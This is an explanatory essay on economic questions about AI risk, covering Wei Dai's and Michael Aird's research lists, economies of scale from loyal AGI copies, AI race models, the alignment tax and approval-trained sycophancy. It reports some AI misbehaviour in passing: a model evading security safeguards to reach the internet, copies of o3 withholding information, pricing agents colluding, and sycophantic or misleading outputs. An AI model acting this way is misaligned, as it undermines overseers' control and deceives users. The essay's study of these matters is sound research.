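# Wei Dai's list of AI-risk problems for economists

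## What did Wei Dai ask economists to study, and why?

Michael Aird, not Wei Dai, wrote the 2021 list *Problems in AI risk that economists could potentially contribute to*, according to Aird's own catalogue of such lists, *A central directory for open research questions* (2020, last updated December 2022). Aird has helped to lead the AI governance team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. His list is easy to credit to Dai because Dai wrote one for philosophers in 2019 with almost the same title. The directory gives the title, author and year of the economists' list, but none of its questions.

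It is less clear where Aird first posted the list, but it may have been on his short-form page, a running thread for brief notes. A comment there from 2 January 2021 links to Dai's *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019). Dai's own economic questions are scattered across his posts and comments.

Dai is a computer engineer who wrote an open-source cryptography library. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he posted to the Cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for programmers interested in privacy, from 1994 to 1996. He has posted on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, since 2009.

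### Dai's economic questions

Dai writes mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people can. Economists in this area often prefer the term transformative AI, which means AI that affects the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition depends only on AI's effects, so a collection of narrower systems could meet it without any one of them being an AGI.

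Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) explains it to economists as a case of incomplete contracts. A contract between a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it, cannot cover every circumstance. If a builder's contract fixes the price and the finishing date but not the grade of the wiring, the builder can save money by using cheaper wiring. An AI developer, like the principal, specifies a reward, a score that training pushes the system to raise, and the reward also leaves things out. The system may then be excellent at optimising while its designer remains unsure what it is optimising. Courts, custom and ordinary decency fill many of the gaps in contracts between people, but a developer cannot assume that anything similar will fill the gaps in a reward.

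Intent alignment is a narrower idea, meaning that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants, whatever that is. Several of Dai's economic worries arise even if engineers achieve this. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), he argued that AGI workers loyal to one person would let companies, or whole countries, grow far larger than human organisations can. This argument assumes that engineers have achieved intent alignment, so better engineering would not resolve the concern.

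By November 2025 Dai had, by his own account, tried to explain several other economic problems to people. A developer that accepts safety constraints may lose the race to one that does not. AI systems may manipulate people, either because someone wants them to or as a side effect of some other aim. Extra wealth from AI would not end conflict over things that not everyone can have at once, such as high status.

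Much of this has the structure of an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that caused it. If a company skips safety tests to release a model a month sooner, it gets the extra sales, but most of the added risk falls on other people. Contests for status are similar. When one family pays for private tutors, it raises the standard that every other family's child has to meet.

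Dai drew a warning from that contest in a LessWrong comment. He wrote that nobody had thought ahead about how status would affect birth rates and parents' spending on their children, and that academic theory had lagged well behind events. He concluded that people govern badly even when a problem develops slowly, and he asked what comparable dynamics they would miss with AI. He suggested status, since nobody seemed to be studying it in connection with AI. If he is right about the lag, economists who wait for good data on AGI before they theorise about it will finish too late to be useful. But theory without data is often wrong, and much of the profession's reluctance reflects how economists weigh the risk of being wrong against the risk of being late.

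### The 2019 list for philosophers

Dai's list for philosophers contains his clearest statement of why he wanted outsiders involved. He first wrote it as a comment following up on a question he had asked the philosopher William MacAskill in an online question-and-answer session, then moved it to its own post. He suggested that one reason people with a background in philosophy stay away from AI alignment is that they do not know how many of its problems are philosophical, so he listed the philosophical problems that had come up in his own thinking.

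There are nine headings. The first is decision theory, including the case of programs that can read one another's source code before they act. Others concern the ethics of infinite or astronomically large universes, what correct philosophical reasoning is and how to build it into an AI, and whether AI will speed up philosophy more or less than other fields. Two headings deal with metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. Dai wanted philosophers to find the metaethical assumptions hidden in proposals for aligning AI, and he favoured designs that would turn out well whichever metaethical theory is correct.

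The remaining headings come close to economics. Under fair distribution, Dai asked whether people should share the benefits of AGI equally or in proportion to the AI services they can afford to buy, and whether past and future people have a claim too. He also asked whether the recipients would use a windfall well if they relied on their own philosophical judgement. Under preference aggregation, he asked how an AI should combine its users' wishes, and how two AIs should combine their own if they merge. Economists have worked on a version of this since 1951, when Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One commenter thought many of Dai's questions had no findable answer, but made an exception for fair distribution and forecasting if researchers treated them as policy analysis.

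Dai wrote most items as a single line, sometimes just a phrase such as "Logical counterfactuals", without explaining the problem or what would count as progress on it. The reader who selected the post for LessWrong's curated feed praised its aim but wanted more detail and background links for each item, so that a philosopher could get started.

Dai's trust in economic tools shows in a longer exchange under the post. Another commenter doubted that defining a rational agent by a utility function (a numerical score for each outcome, which the agent tries to maximise) helps people understand advanced AI. Dai answered that the definition was appealing in theory and "really useful in practice (see the whole field of economics)". Later evidence gives him some support. *An Economy of AI Agents* cites five experimental papers from 2023 to 2025 in which language models made choices about risk and time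 that were consistent with maximising expected utility. It adds that the models were trained on economics textbooks. They may therefore be imitating the theory, and could depart from it in situations that the textbooks do not cover.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, pointed readers to Dai's list in *Technical AGI safety research outside AI* (2019), a set of questions for people in other fields. Aird's directory includes both lists.

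### Why economists have held back

Dai said philosophers were not working on the problems because they did not know about them. Some economists do know about them and still don't work on them. *Alignment problems for economists*, a LessWrong post, describes conversations with several economists who were keen on alignment but thought working on it would endanger their careers. They did not understand the computer science, and they doubted that the journals they relied on would publish the work.

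The post's remedy was to take suitable problems from alignment research and package them for economists. A good candidate would be publishable in an economics journal and need little machine learning. Preferably it would not concern human extinction, which some economists would find embarrassing. Solving it should also take much more work than putting it in a form that an economist can use. If the packaging takes nine tenths of the effort, the person doing it might as well solve the problem too. The writer had no list yet, but suggested starting with mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules under which self-interested participants produce a desired result. One example was a mechanism that gives an AI with bad goals a reason to tell the truth. Another was to adapt the theory of cheap talk, which covers messages that are free to send and that nobody can verify, to AI systems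 that people are trying to contain.

A reader replied that these conditions "all seem to conspire to make any particular problem fairly low impact". The objection has force, because the features that make a question important in AI risk (no precedent, no data, a possible catastrophe) are mostly the ones that make it hard to publish. The post had already argued that an economist who takes up a minor alignment problem would otherwise have done no alignment work, so even a small contribution is a gain. That is true of the economist's time, but the alignment researcher who prepares the problem could have been working on something more important, so the scheme is worthwhile only if preparation takes little time. The post's writer did not rate the scheme's chances highly.

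The economists Ilan Noy and Shakked Noy argue that academic economists have contributed very little to research on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, and seem poised to continue that way. They attribute this to "hardness bias" in the profession's standards, a preference for questions that suit precise and rigorous methods over more important questions that allow only looser ones. AI risk fits this diagnosis well, because nobody can run a trial on the arrival of AGI, whereas a labour economist can measure how a chatbot affects a call centre's output.

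Participants in a forum discussion, *Why does AGI occur almost nowhere, not even just as a remark*, disagreed about how long such a bias could last. One argued that sound economic arguments about AGI would become mainstream as soon as somebody made them. Another replied that sound arguments can take a long time to spread when few people are making them and journals favour established topics. The second view seems more plausible for a field this small, though neither participant had data. The argument about career risk is also based on one writer's conversations.

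Some research has applied established economic theory to AI risk, showing what the theory can and cannot settle. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) applied the economics of delegation to two well-known accounts of how AI could go wrong. In one, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects people to lose influence gradually as they hand more decisions to AI systems that pursue goals slightly different from their own. The economist Robin Hanson had objected that, according to research on delegation, agents do not extract gains as large as this account implies from the people they work for. Economists call these gains agency rents, meaning what an agent keeps beyond the pay needed to get the job done, usually because it knows things that the person it works for does not.

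The post found no conflict between that research and Christiano's account. His scenario does not require huge rents, because its greatest losses happen outside the relationship between principal and agent. The theory cannot be used to judge how likely those losses are. Extensions of it could still help estimate the rents, and so how much influence AI systems might gain. Hanson's objection therefore fails against this scenario, but the scenario gets no support from economics either.

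### Agendas since 2021

Aird's list for economists was one of several. His directory also includes an undated set of longtermist AI policy projects by Risto Uuk, who made it for his own use and not as confident advice to others. *Economics and AI Risk* (Siegmann, 2023), a preliminary agenda written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is much fuller. Charlotte Siegmann treats the safe development of transformative AI as a problem of policy design. Governments could steer research with subsidies and restrictions, and could shape the industry through oversight, competition rules and information-sharing arrangements. These are standard remedies for externalities and market power, so an overlap with Dai's concerns is not evidence that she took them from him.

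The Global Priorities Institute's *GPI Economics Research Agenda* (2024) covers much more than AI. One of its topics is how to forecast unprecedented risks, such as those from new technologies, without solid empirical evidence. A preference for rigorous methods keeps economists away from questions where such evidence is lacking.

Two appeals from 2026 are more direct. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* (2026) is a continually revised guide that is open to contributions. Its writers note that economists are increasingly interested in AI but that their results vary in policy relevance. They want every researcher in the field to be able to name the risk a project addresses and explain how the project would reduce it. By that test, a paper on AI and wages might matter little unless it bears on a risk such as the concentration of power. This advice reverses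 the approach of the packaging scheme, which started with what economists could publish, whatever its importance.

In *Economists, mobilize* (2026), Joel Becker expects many economists to protest that they have little to contribute, and he thinks they are badly wrong. As evidence he cites himself, a former economist who now works on these questions. He considers his output well short of what it should be and is sure that practising economists could improve on it. That is some reason to believe that easy gains remain, but it does not address the incentives that keep junior academics from pursuing them.

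At least one economist has publicly answered a question about Dai's argument. After Anton Korinek announced a free course on the economics of AI in December 2021, a commenter asked him what he thought of Dai's claim that AGI would drastically increase economies of scale. Korinek called it "a pretty plausible scenario but not the only one" and recommended a survey he had written with the economist Philip Trammell.

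## Will AI make coordination much cheaper, and who would gain power?

Economists have long asked why one big firm does not carry out all production. Frank Knight observed in 1933 that the prospect of monopoly profit gives a firm "a powerful incentive to continuous and unlimited expansion", so something must hold firms back. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm grows until organising one more task itself costs more than buying it from another company. Doing the work itself saves the firm the costs of discovering prices and negotiating and enforcing a contract, but it has to organise and supervise more people.

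AI could lower the cost of dealing with other companies or the cost of coordinating within one. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that if AI agents make it cheap to find suppliers and enforce contracts, companies will buy more of what they need from outside and may shrink. Wei Dai focused on costs inside the organisation and forecast the opposite, that organisations would grow.

### Merging goals

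In *trade or merge?* (2008), Wei Dai compared how two companies and two AIs might cooperate. The companies can trade, but they must pay for bargaining and enforcement, and they miss some good deals because each side hides what it knows. Merging avoids some of this, but the owners must then monitor managers and staff who have their own aims. AIs could merge without this ongoing monitoring by building a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of theirs, checking it once during construction, and handing over all their information and assets. Dai thought any society of AIs might voluntarily end up as a single AI. Minds that cannot merge could rewrite themselves to share a goal, but they might need a trusted third party to verify the change, and there would be no third party once only two blocs remained.

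This route requires goals that somebody can identify, compare and average. Language models have no written utility function, and *An Economy of AI Agents* cites work disputing that they have stable preferences at all. Human control is another obstacle, because an AI cannot promise much to another AI if its owner could soon retrain it.

### Copies that serve one person

Dai's later argument, in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, does not depend on utility functions. He imagines a company whose workers are all AGIs intent-aligned to the chief executive. They would not shirk, hide bad news or fight over promotion, and nobody would have to audit them.

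Copies of one AGI, having the same values, could also be honest with each other about private information. Dai explained this with the case of a monopolist that would like to charge each buyer slightly less than the product is worth to that buyer. Buyers will not reveal that figure, so the monopolist sets one price for everybody and loses some sales that would have benefited both sides. Two copies of the AGI could simply ask each other. If a steel monopoly and a car monopoly merged and copies ran both divisions, the steel division could charge the car division what the steel costs to make, and the merged company would sell more cars.

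Considering efficiency alone, Dai saw no reason to stop short of having one AGI run the whole economy. He expected some governments to notice this, nationalise their productive resources and put them under the control of one AGI, which might be loyal to a supreme leader or a small group. Those countries could outcompete any that refused to do the same.

Others had made parts of this argument earlier. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes an AI that avoids the agency problems of human organisations because its parts are perfectly loyal. Dai recalled a paper by Carl Shulman on emulated human brains. He thought AGI organisations could grow larger than organisations of emulated people, because choosing the best emulated person for each job brings in people with different values, whereas copies of an AGI could specialise and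 probably stay loyal.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, purely for illustration, that net output per worker in a firm of n workers is v·n^0.1 − c·n^0.5. The first term is the gain from scale, which rises by about 7% each time the workforce doubles. The second is the cost of coordination, which rises by about 41%. Output per worker is highest when n = (v/5c)^2.5, so the best size is proportional to (1/c)^2.5.

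With v = 1 and c = 0.02, the best size is about 316 workers. If AI cuts c tenfold, to 0.002, the best size grows about 316 times, to 100,000 workers, but output per worker rises by only 78%. In this example, cheaper coordination has a far larger effect on who controls production than on output per worker.

The result depends heavily on the exponents. If coordination cost per worker grew in direct proportion to n, the same tenfold cut would make the firm only about 13 times larger. Real firms also run out of customers, though they can keep growing by entering other industries. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes a model in which falling organisational costs and markets' growing need for similar skills together cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few large ones operating across many industries. The paper adds that large firms need not have market power.

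### How much of the cost comes from conflicting interests?

In the comments on *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo (2020) doubted that coordination costs would decide who wins. He expected AGIs to vary in intelligence even more than people do, and thought those differences would matter more. The illustration gives him some support, since a country with coordination costs ten times higher would match its rival's output per worker if its AIs raised v by about 58%. But his objection holds only while one side keeps the better AI. If rivals can copy or buy models of similar quality, organisation becomes one of the main remaining differences between them.

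Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher summarising Dai's post for a newsletter, asked which coordination costs would disappear. In his experience of large companies, the trouble was that the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily, not that he and the company wanted different things. Loyal AIs might have the same difficulty. In the illustration, removing conflicts of interest makes the best size 316 times larger if they cause nine tenths of c, but less than six times larger if they cause half.

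Dai answered with Robin Hanson's idea that each division of a giant firm could operate much like a separate company, while the chief executive looked for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. Shah replied that the divisions would no longer compete with outside firms, so the owner would lose the information that comes from seeing which firms fail. Dai said the owner could still see from separate accounts which divisions lost money. Those accounts are less useful if each division is the only producer in its field, as Shah imagined, because the owner has nothing to compare it with.

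Shah guessed that this loss was small and came to agree that conflicts of interest are the much larger problem. Dai became a little less certain. Hanson had written that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination", and Dai could not find out which other factors Hanson meant.

### Local knowledge

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who cannot pass it all on. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models this with a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. When only the managers can hold the local knowledge, total output is higher if they also own the cafés. A manager who owns her café and its ovens keeps them even if talks with the chain break down, so she puts more effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes.

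Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to turn much of that knowledge into data that headquarters can use. Central ownership is then sure to be better if λ > 1 + 3α, and it may be better at lower values of λ. Here λ measures how much more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α is the share of that effort's value that the manager could get alone. If α is one half, the threshold for λ is 2.5.

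Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replied that the knowledge could flow the other way. A café chain's headquarters knows about marketing and supply chains, while local staff often follow a manual. A café owner might use AI to do the forecasting and stock planning that once required a large company, and then leave the chain. This depends on many people having access to good AI, and Goldfarb cites the rapid spread of ChatGPT as a reason to expect such access.

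Neither side of this debate quite addresses Dai's case. The café manager needs ownership to motivate her to learn about her customers, but an AGI intent-aligned to the owner would make the effort anyway. Dai would find it harder to answer a more radical reading of Hayek, given in the short working note *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational*, that the knowledge a planner needs does not exist until people trade with something at stake. Divisions of a giant firm could trade with one another, but the same owner would bear every loss, and it is unclear how much such trading would reveal. One AGI in charge of everything would also repeat its mistakes everywhere, whereas separate firms make different mistakes that partly cancel out.

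### Would a state do it?

Shah thought governments were the danger, since competition law already stops companies from gaining too much power. Dai first answered that such laws exist partly because monopolies make a country less efficient. He argued that if AGI removed that inefficiency, competition between countries would push governments to allow giant firms. He later accepted that voters' fear of concentrated power also keeps the laws in place. He also recalled that many people in the West favoured central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs, and conceded that this was a reason to be wary of forecasts based on theory, including his own.

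Shah then asked what countries compete for, because a country with a less efficient economy does not vanish. Dai pointed to military conflict, prestige, and the tendency of authoritarian governments to centralise anyway. He said countries that resisted might survive but would steadily lose influence. An existing dictator would not have to overcome Ngo's earlier objection that making every AGI loyal to one person amounts to declaring that person dictator, which is hard to persuade people to accept.

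The weakest step in Dai's argument is from efficiency to dominance. A one-time gain of 78% in output per worker, as in the illustration, would leave a resisting country poorer than its rival but still able to defend itself. Dai's conclusion follows only if the advantage keeps growing or a state can quickly turn it into military superiority.

### Teams of AI agents

Among experiments with language models, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) came closest to testing the assumption that copies work well together. It put ten copies of one model in a simulated workplace for 20 rounds and told them all to maximise the group's revenue. Each copy needed information that others held, and sharing was free. A simple program completed about 204 tasks by always asking for information, sharing it and submitting its work. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that figure, Claude Sonnet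 4 reached 65%, OpenAI's o3 reached 17%, and GPT-4.1-mini reached 6%. Across the eight models tested, general capability did not predict the score.

When the researchers made the software answer every request automatically, o3's score rose to 95%. It could do the work, but its copies had been withholding information from one another, although they gained nothing by it. A small bonus for sharing information improved the performance of models with this problem. Identical copies with identical instructions therefore do not necessarily act on a common goal. This shows that copying a model does not produce intent alignment, but it does not refute Dai, who assumes that engineers have already achieved it. All eight models date from 2025.

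Copies of a model have an advantage when they need to make the same choice. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), which covers about 53,000 games, found that two copies tend to choose the same action. Some models did badly in games where the players must take different roles, because both copies reasoned their way to the same role. A company could solve that by assigning the roles.

Larger teams face other difficulties. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,620 experiments with three open models, dividing the data for 30 computing problems among teams of 2 to 100 copies. For one of these models, GPT-OSS-120B, even teams of two had success rates 15% to 49% lower, in relative terms, than a single agent with all the data. On the hardest problems, success fell to zero in teams of 50 or more. The agents often gathered enough information but failed to combine it into a correct answer. This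 supports Shah, since the agents had nothing to gain from misleading one another.

The type of work matters at least as much as the number of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with single agents across 260 configurations, giving both the same computing budget. Teams' results ranged from 81% better than single agents' on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, to 70% worse on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. Teams whose members worked separately amplified errors about 17-fold, compared with about four-fold under a central coordinator. A growing company would buy more computing power as it added agents, so the fixed budget probably makes large teams look worse than they would be in practice.

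Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of 1 to 32 AI agents on web programming. The amount of text each agent processed, a measure of cost, was lowest in teams of around eight and rose in larger teams. This is weaker evidence of a limit on team size because the measure leaves out the quality of the finished software.

### Agreements between rivals

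Easier coordination inside one organisation concentrates power in whoever runs it. Easier agreements between organisations can let them stay separate, and could help rival AI developers or countries avoid a race that none of them wants. Forethought, a research organisation, expects near-term AI to make it much easier for groups to find deals that benefit everyone and to hold one another to account. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes how two programs that can read each other's source code can each cooperate on condition that the other will, even in a single encounter where people would have reason to cheat.

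The same ability helps sellers cooperate against their customers. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which sellers offered identical goods and most standard pricing algorithms ended up charging close to cost. Language models that saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every period kept prices well above cost when they faced one another. Models that received summaries and revised their pricing plan only every 25 or 50 periods moved towards competitive prices. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded more when they could message one another. Oversight reduced this collusion, but less reliably when the sellers were under pressure.

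These were simulated markets, and keeping a price high is much easier than keeping an arms agreement, where one violation could be decisive and each side can hide what it is doing. Bargaining agents may also fail to reach agreements that people would have reached. According to *An Economy of AI Agents*, a negotiator often does better by sending an agent that is less eager to settle, and owners can set an AI's eagerness almost as they like. If both sides choose very stubborn agents, they may lose a deal that would have benefited both. The chapter also cites a 2025 experiment in which some AI agents got much better deals than others, so even where agreements become easier to reach, the side with the better model may take most of the gain.

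## Will competing AI companies pay for safety and refrain from manipulating users?

The alignment tax is the extra money, time or lost performance involved in building an aligned AI instead of an unaligned one. It includes the time spent on extra safety tests before a release and the progress lost when engineers move from improving a model to studying how it could fail. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Paul Christiano distinguishes two responses. One is to get developers to pay the tax, by persuading them individually or helping them agree to all pay it. The other is to reduce the tax, by making existing algorithms easier to align or speeding up work on those that are already easy to align.

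Wei Dai worries that competition discourages AI companies from paying for safety. Competition may also discourage honesty, since a company can earn more from a chatbot that flatters or misleads its users.

### Two companies

A made-up example shows how competition can defeat both companies' interest in safety. If both pay the alignment tax, each earns 40. If one skips it, the skipper earns 80 because it has a better product on sale sooner, and the payer earns 10. If both skip, each earns 50. Each decision to skip also costs each company 10 in expected losses from a catastrophe. Subtracting those losses gives these results:

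| | B pays | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 40 each | A gets 0, B gets 70 |
| **A skips** | A gets 70, B gets 0 | 30 each |

Company A gets 30 more by skipping paying for safety, whatever B does. It gets 70 instead of 40 if B pays, and 30 instead of 0 if B skips. B faces the same choice, so both skip and get 30 each, although they would have got 40 each if both had paid. A charge of more than 30 for skipping would make paying the better choice for each company, whatever its rival did.

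Before catastrophe losses, two companies that both pay the tax each earn only 10 less than two that both skip it. A company that pays while its rival skips earns 40 less than if it had skipped too, because it loses customers as well as paying the tax. Competition can therefore make even a cheap precaution unattractive. If research, Christiano's second response, cut the commercial gain from skipping from 40 to less than 10, both companies would pay without any charge, because their own catastrophe losses would deter them from skipping.

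### Races with more developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners.

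A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team cuts safety until the added risk outweighs the better chance of winning. The result depends on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses s = μ/(en).
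- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the greatest risks.
- If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the team in second place.

In each case s cannot exceed 1. The most capable team always wins, so cutting corners does not change who wins. It only makes the winner more dangerous. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

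| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Having more teams raises the risk here because cutting safety hurts a team only if it wins, and a team with four rivals probably won't. Information about the teams' capabilities also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut safety.

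Both results have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make the race safer if capability matters enough. With μ = 10, the risk is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team rarely beats four others. When enmity is low and cutting corners matters a lot, the race can be safer if all teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

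Lower enmity always reduces the risk. If five teams know nothing about capability and μ is 2, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore recommend building trust. They also favour merging teams, but mergers would concentrate power, which is the danger Dai describes in his argument about economies of scale.

The model describes one race for one prize. It leaves out customers, courts and regulators, as well as the good profits that developers may still earn by coming second. These omissions probably make it too pessimistic about ordinary commercial products. They matter less if the first company to build a very powerful AI could shut out its competitors.

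### Customers and courts

Companies also lose money when their AI misbehaves. A bank won't buy a system that leaks its records, and a company whose product injures people may have to pay damages. Some of the alignment tax is therefore ordinary spending on quality that companies would choose anyway.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can raise safety standards, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that a leading company does more to raise standards but also speeds up the whole field.

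Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing ahead to set an example also gives its rivals a reason to race. If he is right that even Anthropic's standards are far too low, the example would not justify the added racing.

Customers pay for reliability that they notice and that affects them, which leaves out most of the externality from catastrophic risk. Liability covers part of that externality, but damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns, and no court would exist to award them after human extinction. Amodei wants to keep existing liability rules but thinks they are not enough without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees. Dai goes further and thinks safety requires overriding the market somehow, for instance through international agreements or government bans.

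### What safety is worth to society

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimated how much a whole society should pay to reduce existential risk from AI. When US agencies assess safety rules, they value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

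The right amount to spend also depends on how well spending works. If g is the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk, Jones's condition is

g/(1 − g) = η × δ × V

η is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With the cautious values η = 0.01, δ = 1% and V = 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 1.8% of GDP.

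In the main case, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Jones also assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. In 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these calculations.

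The least certain input is how much safety the money would buy, which nobody has measured on anything like this scale. Jones chose a wide range for it, and the average depends on that choice. His result still shows that large spending can be justified without a high risk or any concern for the distant future.

An AI company counting only its own losses would spend much less on safety than society should. Jones concludes that the market outcome is almost certainly inefficient, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. Such a tax would fall on careful and careless developers alike, so unlike the charge in the two-company example, it would not penalise skipping precautions. However, the research it funds might reduce the alignment tax.

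### The delays of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the most advanced AI work everywhere.

Two companies nevertheless delayed their own training that autumn. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, by at least six weeks. He says that no incident prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and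 make the model harder to steal (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). He calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) explained that Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime, and thought the estimate was slightly too low. The estimate measures only lost time, so it leaves out whatever Anthropic achieves in six weeks of work on security and alignment.

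Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects that doing this throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates agree roughly, but this is weak confirmation because they share a forecasting model.

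It is harder to tell how much Anthropic loses by the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a training run and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another said that moving researchers to safety work was a further real loss. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees out of the teams that build its models. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, which is surprising if investors expected it to fall behind, but the rise may be due to rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption.

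The two-company example is therefore too simple, since real companies do bear some of the alignment tax. They seem to accept amounts that keep them in the race. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic that year, writes that employees who believe their company will do more good than its rivals can excuse compromises on safety as necessary to stay ahead. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much it took to justify any decision that risked falling behind. In the race model this belief would appear as enmity, because a team that distrusts its rivals places little value on their success, so even a sincere concern for safety can make the race more dangerous.

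Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just separate decisions to slow down. AI might make agreements on pacing easier to negotiate and monitor, but somebody must still judge whether a company has taken enough care. One proposal would require companies to convince outside auditors that a model is safe. Westover (2026) replied in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Under strong pressure to let development continue, auditors might approve dangerous work. A charge for skipping precautions would have the same weakness, since it works only if the regulator can tell when a company has skipped them.

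### Training on approval, engagement or sales

A developer can train a chatbot on people's approval by having them choose between its answers and making the preferred kind more likely. This rewards whatever people like at that moment. If flattery wins slightly more often than honest criticism, the chatbot will learn to flatter, even though nobody asked it to. If the developer trains on engagement, a user who returns every day counts as a success, whether the chatbot has helped that person or made them dependent. Training on sales rewards false claims as much as true ones if buyers cannot tell them apart.

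In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competition for an audience can produce dishonesty as a side effect. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for products listed on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters who chose between pairs of messages.

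El and Zou trained the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers told the models to stay truthful, and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. These are the results of the version with comments, on products, candidates and articles that the models had not trained on:

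| Task and model | Win rate against untrained model | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

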